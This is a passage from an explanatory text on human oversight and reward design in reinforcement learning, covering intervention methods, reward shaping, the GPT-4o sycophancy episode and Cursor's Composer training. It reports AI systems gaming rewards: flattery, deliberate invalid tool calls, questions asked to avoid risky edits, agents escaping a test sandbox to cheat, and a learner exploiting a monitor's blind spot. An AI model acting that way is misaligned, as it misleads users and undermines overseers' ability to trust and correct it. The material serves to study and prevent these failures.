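Designers of these methods have had to guess when and how people intervene, and many have tested their algorithms on simulated supervisors. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) checked the usual assumptions against real behaviour. Eight people experienced in operating robots remotely each supervised a simulated arm as it learned three tasks with Luo and colleagues' HIL-SERL method. They watched two camera views and could take over with a 3D mouse. Across the 24 runs, participants controlled the arm for about 40,000 of about 200,000 recorded steps.

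To score these steps, the researchers first trained a strong reference policy for each task and estimated how valuable each situation and action was. They report three findings.

**People stepped in when progress stalled.** The robot's actions were about as good, relative to the best available action, when people intervened as at other times. The difference was that the value of the robot's situation had levelled off or fallen in the preceding steps. This goes against the common assumption that supervisors react to a single bad action.

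The researchers turned this into a rule that predicts takeovers from progress over the previous nine steps. On held-out data, it identified 61% of intervention moments, compared with 45% for a rule based on bad actions, but only 17.5% of the interventions it predicted took place. Stalled progress therefore predicts interventions better than single bad actions do, but still not precisely. According to the paper, participants intervened when they judged the robot unsuccessful or too slow. If their instructions used similar words, the finding partly reflects the instructions.

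**Corrections were often poor.** By the reference policy's estimates, a typical correction left the robot about 3.2 times as many steps from the goal as the best action would have, compared with 1.9 times for demonstrations. In 83% of the stretches under human control, the robot made slower progress than it would have under the reference policy, and in 30% it moved further from success. The person's action was better than the robot's own in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant. These scores come from a learned estimate, which may undervalue a good strategy that the reference policy never tried, but the gap between corrections and demonstrations is large.

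In situations where people corrected the robot, its final trained policy often preferred a different action, which the reference estimate rated at least as highly as the correction. The researchers think people and robots had settled on different solutions, such as one grasping an object from the left and the other from the right. A learner that has to copy the person while pursuing its own solution may face conflicting goals.

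The first finding suggests a weakness in methods that penalise only the moment before a takeover. If a robot grasps a part badly and then fumbles for a second before the supervisor reacts, these methods penalise the fumbling rather than the grasp. ReF-HIL's window of ten steps, which is one second at that robot's speed, is more likely to include the bad grasp.

### Q-OIL: corrections as hints about where to explore

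Teegavarapu and colleagues concluded that a learner should use corrections as hints rather than answers. Their method, Q-OIL, adds a small bonus to the reward for every step the supervisor controls. The bonus encourages the learner to explore behaviour like the supervisor's. If that behaviour is poor, the task reward can eventually outweigh the bonus.

A bonus for takeovers could easily backfire. With a bonus of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.95, the five rescue steps in the earlier example would add about 0.43 to the apparent value of the mistake, for a total of 1.20. The mistake would then look better than immediate success, and the learner would have a reason to get into trouble. Q-OIL prevents this with two value estimates, which training moves towards different targets:

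- **Task estimate:** task reward + discount factor × task estimate for the next step
- **Optimistic estimate:** task reward + bonus + discount factor × task estimate for the next step

The policy follows the optimistic estimate. That estimate values future steps using the task estimate, which contains no bonuses, so a step gains a bonus only if the supervisor controlled it. The mistake before a rescue therefore gets no bonus. This only partly solves the problem of rescues, because the task estimate can still give the mistake some credit for the success that followed.

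In a simple test, a learner had to cross a 20-by-20 grid with help from an unreliable supervisor. With a single estimate, the bonus spread to every square the learner had visited, and the learner got stuck. With two estimates, the values rose steadily towards the goal. On simulated robot tasks, the two-estimate version worked about equally well with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, whereas the single-estimate version got worse as the bonus grew. As the learner improves and the supervisor steps in less, fewer of the steps the learner trains on carry a bonus, so the corrections have less influence.

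Teegavarapu and colleagues then compared Q-OIL with five other methods by having four people each supervise training on two simulated tasks with every method, for 48 runs. Q-OIL did best, while HIL-SERL and RLIF failed to learn within the 8,000 or 12,000 steps allowed. On three tasks with a real robot arm, Q-OIL's success rates were 10 to 50% higher than those of the other methods, with almost 30% less human effort.

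The researchers also used Q-OIL to improve large pretrained policies for a two-armed robot. With Q-OIL, the robot picked up a bottle and put it in the side pocket of a backpack in 50% of attempts. A method that combined reinforcement learning with direct copying of the corrections never completed the task. The supervisor intervened 17 times with Q-OIL and 36 times with the other method. On a task that involved pouring coffee beans from a test tube, Q-OIL succeeded in 70% of attempts and the other method in 30%, though each had only ten attempts.

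These gains are promising, but one person supervised all the training on the single real arm, and the study did not test robots outside the laboratory.

### ReF-HIL and OHP-RL

ReF-HIL uses human actions to limit which actions the learner can choose. Besides the separate value estimate, it learns which actions resemble those that people have taken in a given situation. Within this region, called the fence, the learner can choose the action with the highest estimated value, with no penalty for differing from the person. Training pushes the policy back if it strays outside. Luo and colleagues tested adding a penalty for departing from the reference action inside the fence, on a task in which the robot routed two cable branches into slots. After about 70 minutes, the success rate was 45% with the penalty and 90% without it.

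Removing the separate value reference hurt the finished policy even more, cutting its success on the cable task from 95% to 47%. The fence helped less consistently. Removing it hurt on four of the five tasks but raised success on the fifth, fitting a gear, from 95% to 100%.

Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, treat a takeover as a comparison between two actions. The learner proposed one and the supervisor carried out another, so the supervisor presumably preferred the second. Training moves the policy towards the preferred action and away from the rejected one, with a strength between 0 and 1 that depends on the situation. If the value estimate rates the supervisor's action 0.6 higher than what the learner would do now, the target strength is 0.65. The target is 0.5 when the two are rated equally and 0.35 when the learner's action is rated 0.6 higher. In situations where nobody intervened,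 training pushes the strength towards 0.

This makes the method less dependent on exact corrections. In one test, the supervisor moved the robot away from danger instead of towards the goal. Success at moving a sandbag fell from 68% to 52% for OHP-RL, and from 66% to 30% for SiLRI, which relies more on imitation. But comparisons could not replace the task reward. Without that reward, success at pressing a bell was only 34%, compared with 100% for the full method.

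The table shows how often each finished policy succeeded without help. ReF-HIL's designers ran the tests on the first five tasks, and OHP-RL's designers ran those on the last three.

| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | SiLRI | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 87% | 17% | 55% | 100% (ReF-HIL) |
| Unscrewing a cap | 77% | 2% | 37% | 100% (ReF-HIL) |
| Fitting a gear | 38% | 7% | 10% | 95% (ReF-HIL) |
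| Inserting a plug | 5% | 0% | 0% | 92% (ReF-HIL) |
| Routing two cable branches | 5% | 0% | 0% | 95% (ReF-HIL) |
| Pressing a bell | 64% | 98% | 100% | 100% (OHP-RL) |
| Pushing a ball | 26% | 36% | 46% | 70% (OHP-RL) |
| Moving a sandbag | 12% | 16% | 66% | 68% (OHP-RL) |

ReF-HIL needed only 18 to 63 minutes of active training to reach 90% success on its five tasks. HIL-SERL's figures seem inconsistent with its perfect score at plugging in a USB cable, probably because that result took two and a half hours. In tests by Teegavarapu and colleagues, the older methods likewise needed extra training on one task before they succeeded at all. The newer methods seem to learn faster in the first hour, but these tests don't show that they perform better after long training.

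The rankings also depend on which laboratory runs the comparison. HG-DAgger beat HIL-SERL on all five tasks in ReF-HIL but lost to it on all three in OHP-RL. In both papers, the method that performed best was the one the researchers had designed themselves.

### When takeover is the right choice

Chisari, Welschehold and colleagues (2022), in *Correct Me if I am Wrong*, compared takeovers directly with approval and disapproval. Twelve people trained a simulated arm on four tasks, such as closing a microwave and unplugging a charger. All the policies started from ten demonstrations, and each training session lasted 16 to 29 minutes. Averaged over the tasks, the finished policies had these success rates:

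| What the supervisor could do | What the learner trained on | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Approve or disapprove | Approved behaviour only | 49% |
| Take over (HG-DAgger) | Corrections only | 73% |
| Take over | Corrections and all other behaviour | 85% |
| Take over, or mark behaviour as bad | Corrections and behaviour not marked as bad | 92% |

This result supports taking over when the supervisor can show a better action. It also suggests that the learner should keep the good parts of its own practice, which HG-DAgger throws away. It does not show that takeovers would beat TAMER or COACH by the same margin, because the approval method here simply discarded bad behaviour.

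To take over, the supervisor has to be able to reach a good state from wherever the learner has ended up. Participants in Chisari and colleagues' study said that marking behaviour as bad helped when they could not correct it, such as when the robot arm had twisted into an awkward position or pushed an object out of reach. In such cases it is better to stop the attempt and discard the bad part than to record a clumsy recovery. Takeover is also a poor choice for movements too fast for a person to correct, such as whipping a block out of a Jenga tower.

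An untrained learner needs a human to take over almost constantly, so supervisors usually save effort by recording ten or twenty demonstrations first. After that, short corrections are safer than long interventions, which inflate the learner's estimates of future reward.

How the learner should use corrections depends on how good they are. In simulations with a perfect supervisor, Teegavarapu and colleagues found that imitation methods such as HG-DAgger were competitive, and these methods are simpler to build. With ordinary supervisors and a reliable measure of success, reinforcement learning is the better choice, provided the algorithm doesn't treat the learner's mistakes as the cause of the supervisor's successes.

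## Changing what is rewarded

A change to the reward signal affects every later update, including updates for situations the supervisor has never seen. Changing the reward is therefore an efficient way to correct a widespread fault, but it can also easily introduce a new one.

Changing the reward also makes some of what the learner already knows outdated. Its value estimates predict reward under the old rule, and any stored experience includes rewards calculated under that rule. If a supervisor doubles the collision penalty halfway through a run, someone has to recalculate the stored rewards, or the algorithm will train on both rules at once.

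### Bonuses for progress

When a reward comes only at the end of a task, designers often add a bonus for getting closer to the goal. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm did this in 1998 with a learner that had to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. The learner gained a bonus for moving towards the goal but lost nothing for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles. The robot in the corridor could similarly collect more praise by walking back and forth.

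OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) illustrates badly chosen rewards with a better-known case, the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route rather than for finishing. In the newsletter Memorandum's retelling, the learner found that it could circle a lagoon and knock over the same three targets indefinitely.

The bicycle's bonus did not distinguish new progress from progress over ground that the learner had just given up. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a general repair in 1999. The designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which expresses how promising the situation is. The bonus for moving from s to the next situation s′ is then:

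**F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)**

Here γ is the discount factor. Suppose the bicycle starts at A, 10 metres from the goal, and can ride a loop through B, C and D, which are 9, 8 and 9 metres from the goal. The potential is minus the distance to the goal, so it rises to 0 there, and γ is 0.99. The table compares this bonus with a simple one that gives 1 for each metre the bicycle moves closer to the goal.

| Movement | Simple bonus | Potential-based bonus |
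|---|---|---|
| A to B (10 m to 9 m) | 1 | 1.09 |
| B to C (9 m to 8 m) | 1 | 1.08 |
| C to D (8 m to 9 m) | 0 | −0.91 |
| D to A (9 m to 10 m) | 0 | −0.90 |
| Circling for ever, discounted total | 50.5 | 10 |
| Riding straight to the goal, discounted total | 9.6 | 10 |

Under the simple bonus, riding straight to the goal earns more than this loop only if the reward for arriving exceeds about 45. Under the potential-based bonus, both routes yield exactly 10, so any reward for arriving makes the direct route better.

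The four potential-based bonuses in a lap add up to slightly more than zero, but a policy can't exploit this by looping. If γ were 1, the bonuses would be +1, +1, −1 and −1 and would cancel. With discounting, each step still takes back the potential that the previous step added, so only the starting potential remains over a whole ride. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* corrects a common misstatement here: single steps around a loop can earn a positive bonus, but looping can't raise a policy's total, because the bonus adds the same constant to every policy's total.

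### What the theorem leaves out

*Robusta* (2021) restates the result, which Ng, Harada and Russell proved in both directions. If the bonus has the potential-based form, every policy that is optimal with the bonus is also optimal without it. If it does not, there is some task in which the bonus makes every originally optimal policy suboptimal. Other bonuses don't necessarily do harm in every task, but a designer who uses one has to know the task well enough to rule out harm.

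*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the guarantee requires the potential to be 0 in every situation that ends an attempt. For the bicycle, that includes falling over. A fall at C, 8 metres from the goal, then earns a bonus of +8. This seems absurd, but it brings the total bonus to 10, the same as for any other ride. If the designer leaves the potential of a fall at −8, a ride that goes from A to C and ends there collects only about 2, so the bonus now punishes falling. The designer may well want that, but should put the punishment in the task reward instead, since the theorem no longer applies when the bonus supplies it.

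The theorem also doesn't guarantee faster learning. The same paper notes that speed depends on the potential the designer chooses, and a potential that favours a dead end can slow the learner down. *Off-Policy Shaping Ensembles in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) adds that policies trained with different potentials eventually reach the same optimum but behave differently before then. This matters to a supervisor because most large training runs stop well before any optimum.

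Supervisors often want to reward a kind of action rather than a kind of situation, which is harder to do safely. According to *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), a potential that depends on the action distorts the comparison between actions, so the learner has to add the potential back before it chooses. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that Harutyunyan and colleagues found a way in 2015 to convert any ordinary bonus into a potential-based one, but Behboudian and colleagues later showed that the conversion can still change the best policy. Their alternative reduces the bonus during training until nothing remains. The same paper reports that Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the potential can change over time without losing the guarantee, so a supervisor can revise it in the middle of a run.

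Developers of language models face a version of the circling problem when they score each step of a model's reasoning. If the algorithm adds up the scores, a long series of good-looking steps can earn a higher total than a short correct solution. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports work that substantially reduces this problem by defining the value of a line of reasoning as the lowest score still to come, which extra steps can't raise.

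The biggest limitation of potential-based shaping is that it preserves whatever the original reward favours, including behaviour that exploits a loophole. It therefore doesn't help a supervisor who thinks the learner is pursuing the wrong goal and wants to change it.

### Adding several signals together

Developers of language models usually do want to change the goal, or at least the balance between several goals. They score each answer on several signals, multiply each score by a weight and add up the results. Suppose a user shows a chatbot a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the developer's main signal and 0.3 on a signal that predicts what users will like. A flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has a weight of 1 and the user signal a weight of w, the totals are:

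**candid = 0.8 + 0.3w**

**flattering = 0.6 + 0.9w**

Once w passes one third, the flattering answer gets the higher reward, and training makes flattery more likely in every conversation of this kind. At lower values of w, adding the user signal doesn't change which answer gets the higher reward. (If the developer makes the two weights add up to 1, the equivalent threshold for the user signal's weight is one quarter.)

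The threshold is low because the two answers differ by 0.6 on the user signal but by only 0.2 on the main one. A signal's influence depends on both its weight and how widely its scores vary, so a developer who looks only at the weights can easily misjudge which signal has the most influence.

Changes that are harmless on their own can also flip the ranking when combined. In the next table, the developer starts with a main weight of 1 and a user weight of 0.2, then considers two changes.

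| Change | Main weight | User weight | Candid | Flattering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.2 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Raise the user weight | 1 | 0.25 | 0.875 | 0.825 |
| Lower the main weight | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.635 | 0.645 |

A team that tested each change separately would approve both. The final lead is only 0.01, but training keeps reinforcing the higher-scoring answer, so a small lead can have a large effect over a long run.

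### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something like this seems to have happened to GPT-4o, a model in OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company had been training the model. It first fine-tuned a pretrained model on ideal responses written by people or other models. It then used reinforcement learning with many reward signals, including whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe, whether it followed OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users liked it. For each update, teams tested many small changes independently and then combined them into one model.

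The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI had reason to expect this signal to be useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But the company believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, which probably increased the shift towards sycophancy. In some cases, the model's memory of earlier conversations also made the sycophancy worse.

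A thumbs-up does not show whether an answer helped someone or merely pleased them. In its first, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the fault to giving too much weight to short-term feedback and not fully allowing for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

Before the model's release, its results on OpenAI's test datasets generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. Expert testers also talked to it, as they do with every new model. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed sycophancy for some time but had no test for it in the release process.

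OpenAI therefore had to weigh good numbers against the unease of a few testers. It decided to launch, and later called that decision "the wrong call". The live comparison was weaker evidence than it looked, because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the update had added to the reward. If training pushes a model towards answers that earn a thumbs-up, getting more of them in a test shows that the training worked, but not whether the answers are better for the people who receive them.

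The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. OpenAI watched early use over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with each conversation. This quickly reduced much of the harm without any retraining. On Monday 28 April, OpenAI began restoring the previous version. This took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults. OpenAI published the longer account on 2 May.

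That account is unusually detailed, but it is OpenAI's early assessment of its own mistake. The explanation fits how weighted sums work and is probably right in outline. However, the account does not give the weights of the signals or report an experiment that removed one change at a time, so it is unknown how much of the flattery came from the thumbs signal and how much from the other changes.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems of behaviour and personality block a release, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the metrics look good. It also planned to let some volunteers try models before launch. These changes affect how the company checks a new reward, but they don't determine how much weight a thumbs-up should have.

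### Composer: a new version every five hours

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, works on a much shorter cycle. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how the company trains its coding model, Composer, on the reactions of real users. Developers usually train such models on simulated programming tasks. A computer is fairly easy to simulate, but the person directing the model is not, and simulating that person introduces errors.

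Each cycle has four stages:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the small units of text that a language model reads and writes) from people's work with the current version.
2. Software turns their reactions into reward signals.
3. The training algorithm adjusts the model.
4. The new version goes through a set of tests, and Cursor releases it if nothing has become significantly worse.

The cycle takes about five hours, so the company can release several versions in a day. The short cycle also means that nearly all the training data comes from the version being trained. Jackson and colleagues warn that data from older versions would make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Even with data from the current version, the signal is so noisy that each update needs a large batch.

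Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users. The model's edits stayed in people's code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response delays were 10.3% shorter. The gains are modest, and Cursor's post gives no sample sizes or margins of error. But the first two measures record what programmers did after seeing the model's work, so they are harder to improve through flattery than thumbs-up ratings are.

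The training also produced two loopholes. Composer often has to call tools, for instance to read a file or run a command, and some of its calls are invalid. Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid calls from the training data. Composer then learned to make an invalid call on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, because discarded examples never received a negative reward.

Training excluded the broken calls, but the model could still learn to make them. The likely mechanism is that failed attempts at hard tasks earned negative rewards, which made the model less likely to attempt such tasks properly. Because the probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, other responses had to become more likely as honest attempts became less likely. Broken calls were the only kind of failure that training never penalized, even when they were deliberate. Cursor fixed this by keeping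 the broken calls as negative examples.

The other loophole involved clarifying questions, which are often desirable. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a question. The reward did not distinguish questions the user needed to answer from those that only avoided a risk. Suppose a good edit earns 1, a bad one loses 1 and a question earns 0. An edit with a 40% chance of being good is worth −0.2 on average, so asking scores higher, even if the request is clear.

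The reward also did nothing to discourage questions as they became more frequent. Jackson and colleagues say that the incentive never reversed, and that without a correction the editing rate would have fallen steeply. They noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate, though they don't describe the exact change. One possibility is a small penalty for each question. With a penalty of 0.2, the model in the example would edit whenever its chance of success was above 40% instead of 50%. Too large a penalty would bring back the overeager editing that the company wanted to avoid.

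Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is a bigger risk when a model trains on live use, but also harder to get away with, because people who are trying to get work done will notice. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher score means a better model by definition. But the reward may not capture that even when it comes from real users, since many of GPT-4o's users approved of its flattery. At Cursor, the company's own monitoring, not its users, caught the fall in editing.

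### When cheating costs no more than failing

In July 2026, OpenAI tested some of its AI agents in an environment that was supposed to be sealed, but they reached the open internet and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to the *Fortune* article *AI agents are going rogue* (Nolan and Shao, 2026), some of the test questions were too hard to solve in the intended way, and the attack was part of an elaborate attempt to avoid being caught cheating.

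The article reports that Brad Knox, one of the two researchers behind TAMER, and two co-authors analyzed the test's scoring. They argued that an agent that couldn't answer a question received the same failing grade whether it admitted this or got caught cheating, so it had nothing to lose by cheating. If a correct answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a cheat with even a 1% chance of going unnoticed scores 0.01 on average, while an honest admission scores 0.

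Knox called this one of several likely reasons for what the agents did. It can't be the whole explanation, because a score in a test doesn't change a model unless someone trains on it. The agents must already have had the habit of pursuing such scores, presumably from earlier training. The newsletter EHO Musings criticizes the test in a similar but more cautious way, saying that declaring failure brought zero reward at least in the agents' own estimation.

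Nolan and Shao describe an Anthropic experiment that makes the role of earlier training more plausible. Researchers trained a model on tasks with known loopholes and then gave it new challenges. The model was more willing to break rules for a good grade, and in one simulated cyber exercise it attacked systems outside its assignment to get an answer key.

Penalizing detected cheating can make cheating score worse on average than failing honestly, but only if the penalty is large enough. If an undetected cheat scores 1, an honest failure scores 0, and a cheat goes unnoticed with probability q, the penalty must exceed q ÷ (1 − q). That is about 0.11 when one cheat in ten goes unnoticed, 1 when half do, and 9 when nine in ten do. When detection is poor, the penalty has to be so large that a few false accusations could spoil the training.

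*HACKTRACE* (2026), a study of cheating by models that write code, shows that a penalty can be too small to make cheating earn less than failing. With the two automatic detectors it tested, a solution that passed by cheating still earned about 0.56 and 0.66 after the penalty, while a failed attempt earned about −0.08. Cheating therefore remained the best choice on problems that no honest solution could pass. This did not make cheating common everywhere, since late in training the models cheated only about 1% of the time on problems held back for testing.

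The detector based on self-reports also penalized solutions that passed honestly much more than HACKTRACE's own detector did. It lowered their reward by an average of 0.6, which later rose to 0.75, compared with about 0.01 for HACKTRACE's detector. Honest passes were somewhat less common with the self-report detector (16.8% against 21.5%), but with only seven pairs of runs, the difference could be due to chance.

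The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the training of a coding model called Beam. A second model examined every solution that passed the tests, and any cheat it detected received zero reward. This removes the benefit of a detected cheat, but makes it worse than an honest failure only if an honest failure receives more than zero. The developers also made cheating harder by testing each solution in a separate environment, so that Beam could not tamper with the tests, and by removing project history that might contain the answer.

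Another remedy is to reward a model for admitting that it can't complete a task as given. OpenAI has said since the incident that it is using more graders that reward models for correctly identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely. The grader has to check that the task really was broken. Otherwise, if success earned 1, failure earned 0 and stopping always earned 0.2, a learner would do best to give up whenever its chance of success was below 20%. This would recreate the loophole that Composer found in clarifying questions.

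### A checklist for changing a reward

1. List the outcomes that ought to score differently and work out what each would earn under the new reward. Include an honest failure, a detected cheat, an undetected cheat, a refusal to try, a question to the user and an invalid output.
2. If the change adds a bonus for progress, use the potential-based form and set the potential to 0 wherever an attempt can end. For any other bonus, calculate what the learner could earn by going round in circles.
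3. For a weighted sum, take pairs of good and bad answers and find the weight at which the bad one wins. Repeat this with all the planned changes combined, and keep the number of signals small. As *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* warns, each added component gives the learner something new to exploit.
4. Compare a penalty with the gain it has to outweigh, and measure how often it falls on honest behaviour.
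5. Look at what the software throws away. If a learner can get its failures discarded, it can avoid being penalised for them.
6. Check the tasks and the grader before blaming the learner. Beam's developers looked for tasks that no attempt had solved, and for nearly identical solutions that had received different grades.
7. Keep at least one measure of quality out of the reward, and give human testers the power to stop a release.
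8. Track how often the learner does ordinary things, such as editing, asking or giving up, because a sudden change in one of these rates may reveal a loophole before the score does.
9. Save the previous version of the learner together with the reward that produced it, and decide in advance what would make you go back.

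## Deciding when to step in

Approving an action, taking the controls and changing a reward all require a supervisor to notice that something is wrong. A training run can last for millions of steps, far more than anyone can watch closely, so the supervisor's attention is often the scarcest resource in training. Someone has to decide which moments to watch and how strong the signs of trouble must be before anyone steps in.

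### Weighing harm against interruption

The basic rule compares two costs. The supervisor should step in when:

**probability of harm × cost of the harm > cost of interrupting**

If a takeover uses $1 of an operator's time and a broken gripper costs $500, the operator should take over whenever the chance of a break exceeds 1 in 500. This rule is right even though 499 out of 500 takeovers at that threshold will be unnecessary.

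The cost of interrupting is the easiest of the three quantities to estimate. It consists mostly of staff time, idle equipment and the practice that the learner misses. (Some learners also change their behaviour because people interrupt them, which is harder to price.)

Past records can provide an estimate of the probability of harm if the harm happens often enough to count. If it has never happened, the records give only an upper limit. As a rule of thumb, n attempts without an accident are compatible with a true accident rate of up to about 3 ÷ n. After 1,000 attempts without an accident, the true rate could therefore still be about 3 in 1,000, which is above the threshold for the gripper. The cost of the harm may be a known repair bill or little more than a guess, as with an attack on another company's computers.

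Rough estimates of an action's value are still useful if the supervisor knows how large their errors can be. Let β be the largest error in any estimate. Abel and colleagues prove that if the supervisor blocks every action whose estimate is more than 2β below the highest one, the best action is always allowed, and no allowed action is more than 4β worse than it. For example, if estimates are accurate to within 5 points and the highest is 80, the supervisor blocks everything rated below 70. An action rated 70 could be worth 65 while the best is worth 85, a gap of 20. The 4β limit applies to each action separately, so losses within it can still add up over a long attempt.

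### A person blocks, then a classifier takes over

Some harms are so bad that supervisors try to block every instance instead of weighing each case. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested whether a learner could master a task this way without a single catastrophe, and how much human labour it would take. Their learners played three Atari games, where losing does no real harm, so the researchers chose certain events to count as catastrophes.

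Training had three stages:

1. For about four and a half hours, one of the researchers watched every frame of a slowed-down game. When the learner chose a catastrophic action, the person substituted a safe one and the learner received a penalty.
2. The researchers trained an image classifier, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions.
3. The person left. The Blocker watched the learner for another 12 to 24 hours, with the game at full speed.

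The Blocker scored each action and stopped any with a score above a threshold. The researchers wanted it to catch every action that should be blocked, so they preferred a low threshold and accepted some needless blocking. If the learner couldn't learn the game at that setting, they could raise the threshold until it did.

| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result under the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
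| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | Shooting the player's own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on Level 1 | One death per 10,000 frames, down from one per 200 |

Without oversight, learners caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The Pong Blocker also worked on other learners, including one that the researchers had rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

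Road Runner was harder because the learner could score more points by dying at the right moment and replaying part of Level 1 than by playing Level 2. An early version of the Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the learner found another. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited for the Coyote to kill it. This position looked unlike the Blocker's training examples, which is presumably why the Blocker didn't intervene. The death rate rose almost to that of a learner with no oversight.

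Saunders and colleagues then checked the 20,000 frames they had used to train the Blocker and found mistakes in the labels. Correcting labels for twenty minutes and retraining the Blocker cut the death rate by a factor of 20, but not to zero. Reinforcement learning had in effect searched for cases the Blocker got wrong, so the Blocker's accuracy on past examples was a poor predictor of its later performance.

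The researchers also tried a large penalty without any blocking, but those learners never stopped causing catastrophes entirely. In Pong, this was because the learner forgot. Even after it had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3, and it occasionally had to repeat the mistake to relearn how bad it was. The Blocker therefore had to stay in place even after the person stopped supervising.

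The human labour needed to train a Blocker follows a simple formula:

**time = time per label × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed**

In Pong, a person took 0.8 seconds to label each observation, one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, and the Blocker needed 120 examples of catastrophes. Collecting them therefore took about 4.4 hours. Once the learner had become more careful, only about one observation in 100,000 was a catastrophe. At that rate, collecting 120 examples would take about 110 days of non-stop watching. Saunders and colleagues projected at least a year for Montezuma's Revenge, where the learner might need 100 million frames just to reach every room with a dangerous ledge.

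This experiment is old and used a small image classifier. A person could also avert every catastrophe in it at the last moment, without any skill at the game. That is not possible for a driver who enters a bend too fast. But the formula still applies to any monitor that learns from human labels, and it implies that the safer the learner is, the longer people must watch to collect examples of danger. Saunders and colleagues suggested having learners seek out catastrophes early, perhaps in simulation, and calling the person only when the learner comes near danger or meets an unfamiliar situation.

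### Letting software call for help

ThriftyDAgger, a variant of DAgger, uses novelty and risk to decide when a person should intervene. A situation is novel if it is unlike those in the training data. Researchers often measure this by training several policies on the same data and checking how much their chosen actions differ. A situation is risky if the learner is likely to fail in it, which a value estimate can predict.

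A rule for deciding when a human should step in needs to measure both how unfamiliar a situation is and how dangerous it is. A robot carrying a glass along the edge of a table may be in a familiar but dangerous situation, while a new tablecloth is unfamiliar but harmless. A designer can also set the thresholds for these measures to fit the attention available. If an operator has time for 5% of the steps, the thresholds should be set so that only about 5% of recent steps exceed them.

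But the right moment to help changes as the learner improves. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) argue in *UniIntervene++* that fixed rules and estimates made before training therefore become outdated. Their system learns when to intervene while the robot's policy is learning the task. At each decision point, a scheduler gives control to the robot's own policy, a controller that steers the arm back towards a recorded demonstration, or a program that combines ready-made movements using the estimated positions of objects.

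The scheduler chooses the option with the highest estimated value, which it learns from the task reward minus penalties for each call for help and for the time each option takes. The basic rule is therefore built into its reward. In a simplified example, if help succeeds 90% of the time and each call carries a penalty of 0.2, calling for help is worth 0.7. The scheduler should call for help while the policy alone succeeds 60% of the time, and stop once the policy succeeds more than 70% of the time.

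The scheduler has to detect when the policy has improved. If it always called for help, it would have no data on how the policy performs alone, so the system reserves short periods in which the policy must act unassisted. The policy passes if it completes the task, or if it makes enough progress along the demonstrated path without straying too far from it. The next period is longer after several passes in a row and shorter after straying or a safety problem.

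Lin and colleagues tested the system on five tasks with one real robot arm. Two systems in the comparison, AutoSERL and the original UniIntervene, also automate some of the help.

| Method | Average success | Human intervention rate |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.67% | 54.03% |
| AutoSERL | 73.67% | 14.29% |
| UniIntervene | 83.67% | 18.84% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.67% | 0.77% |

The drop in human intervention is much more striking than the gain in success. But people had to do some of the work earlier, by providing demonstrations and building the program of ready-made movements. A person also remained available to take over for safety, so fewer interventions didn't necessarily mean less time spent watching.

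In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) let the operator decide when to step in but provided earlier warning. Their system, PHIL, shows the robot's planned path in a headset, laid over the real workspace. Each plan covers the next 1.5 seconds, and a new one appears every half second. The operator takes over when the path looks wrong. The policy keeps proposing paths during the takeover, so the operator can also see when it is safe to hand back control. The software records each rejected plan alongside what the operator did instead, and training favours the operator's version.

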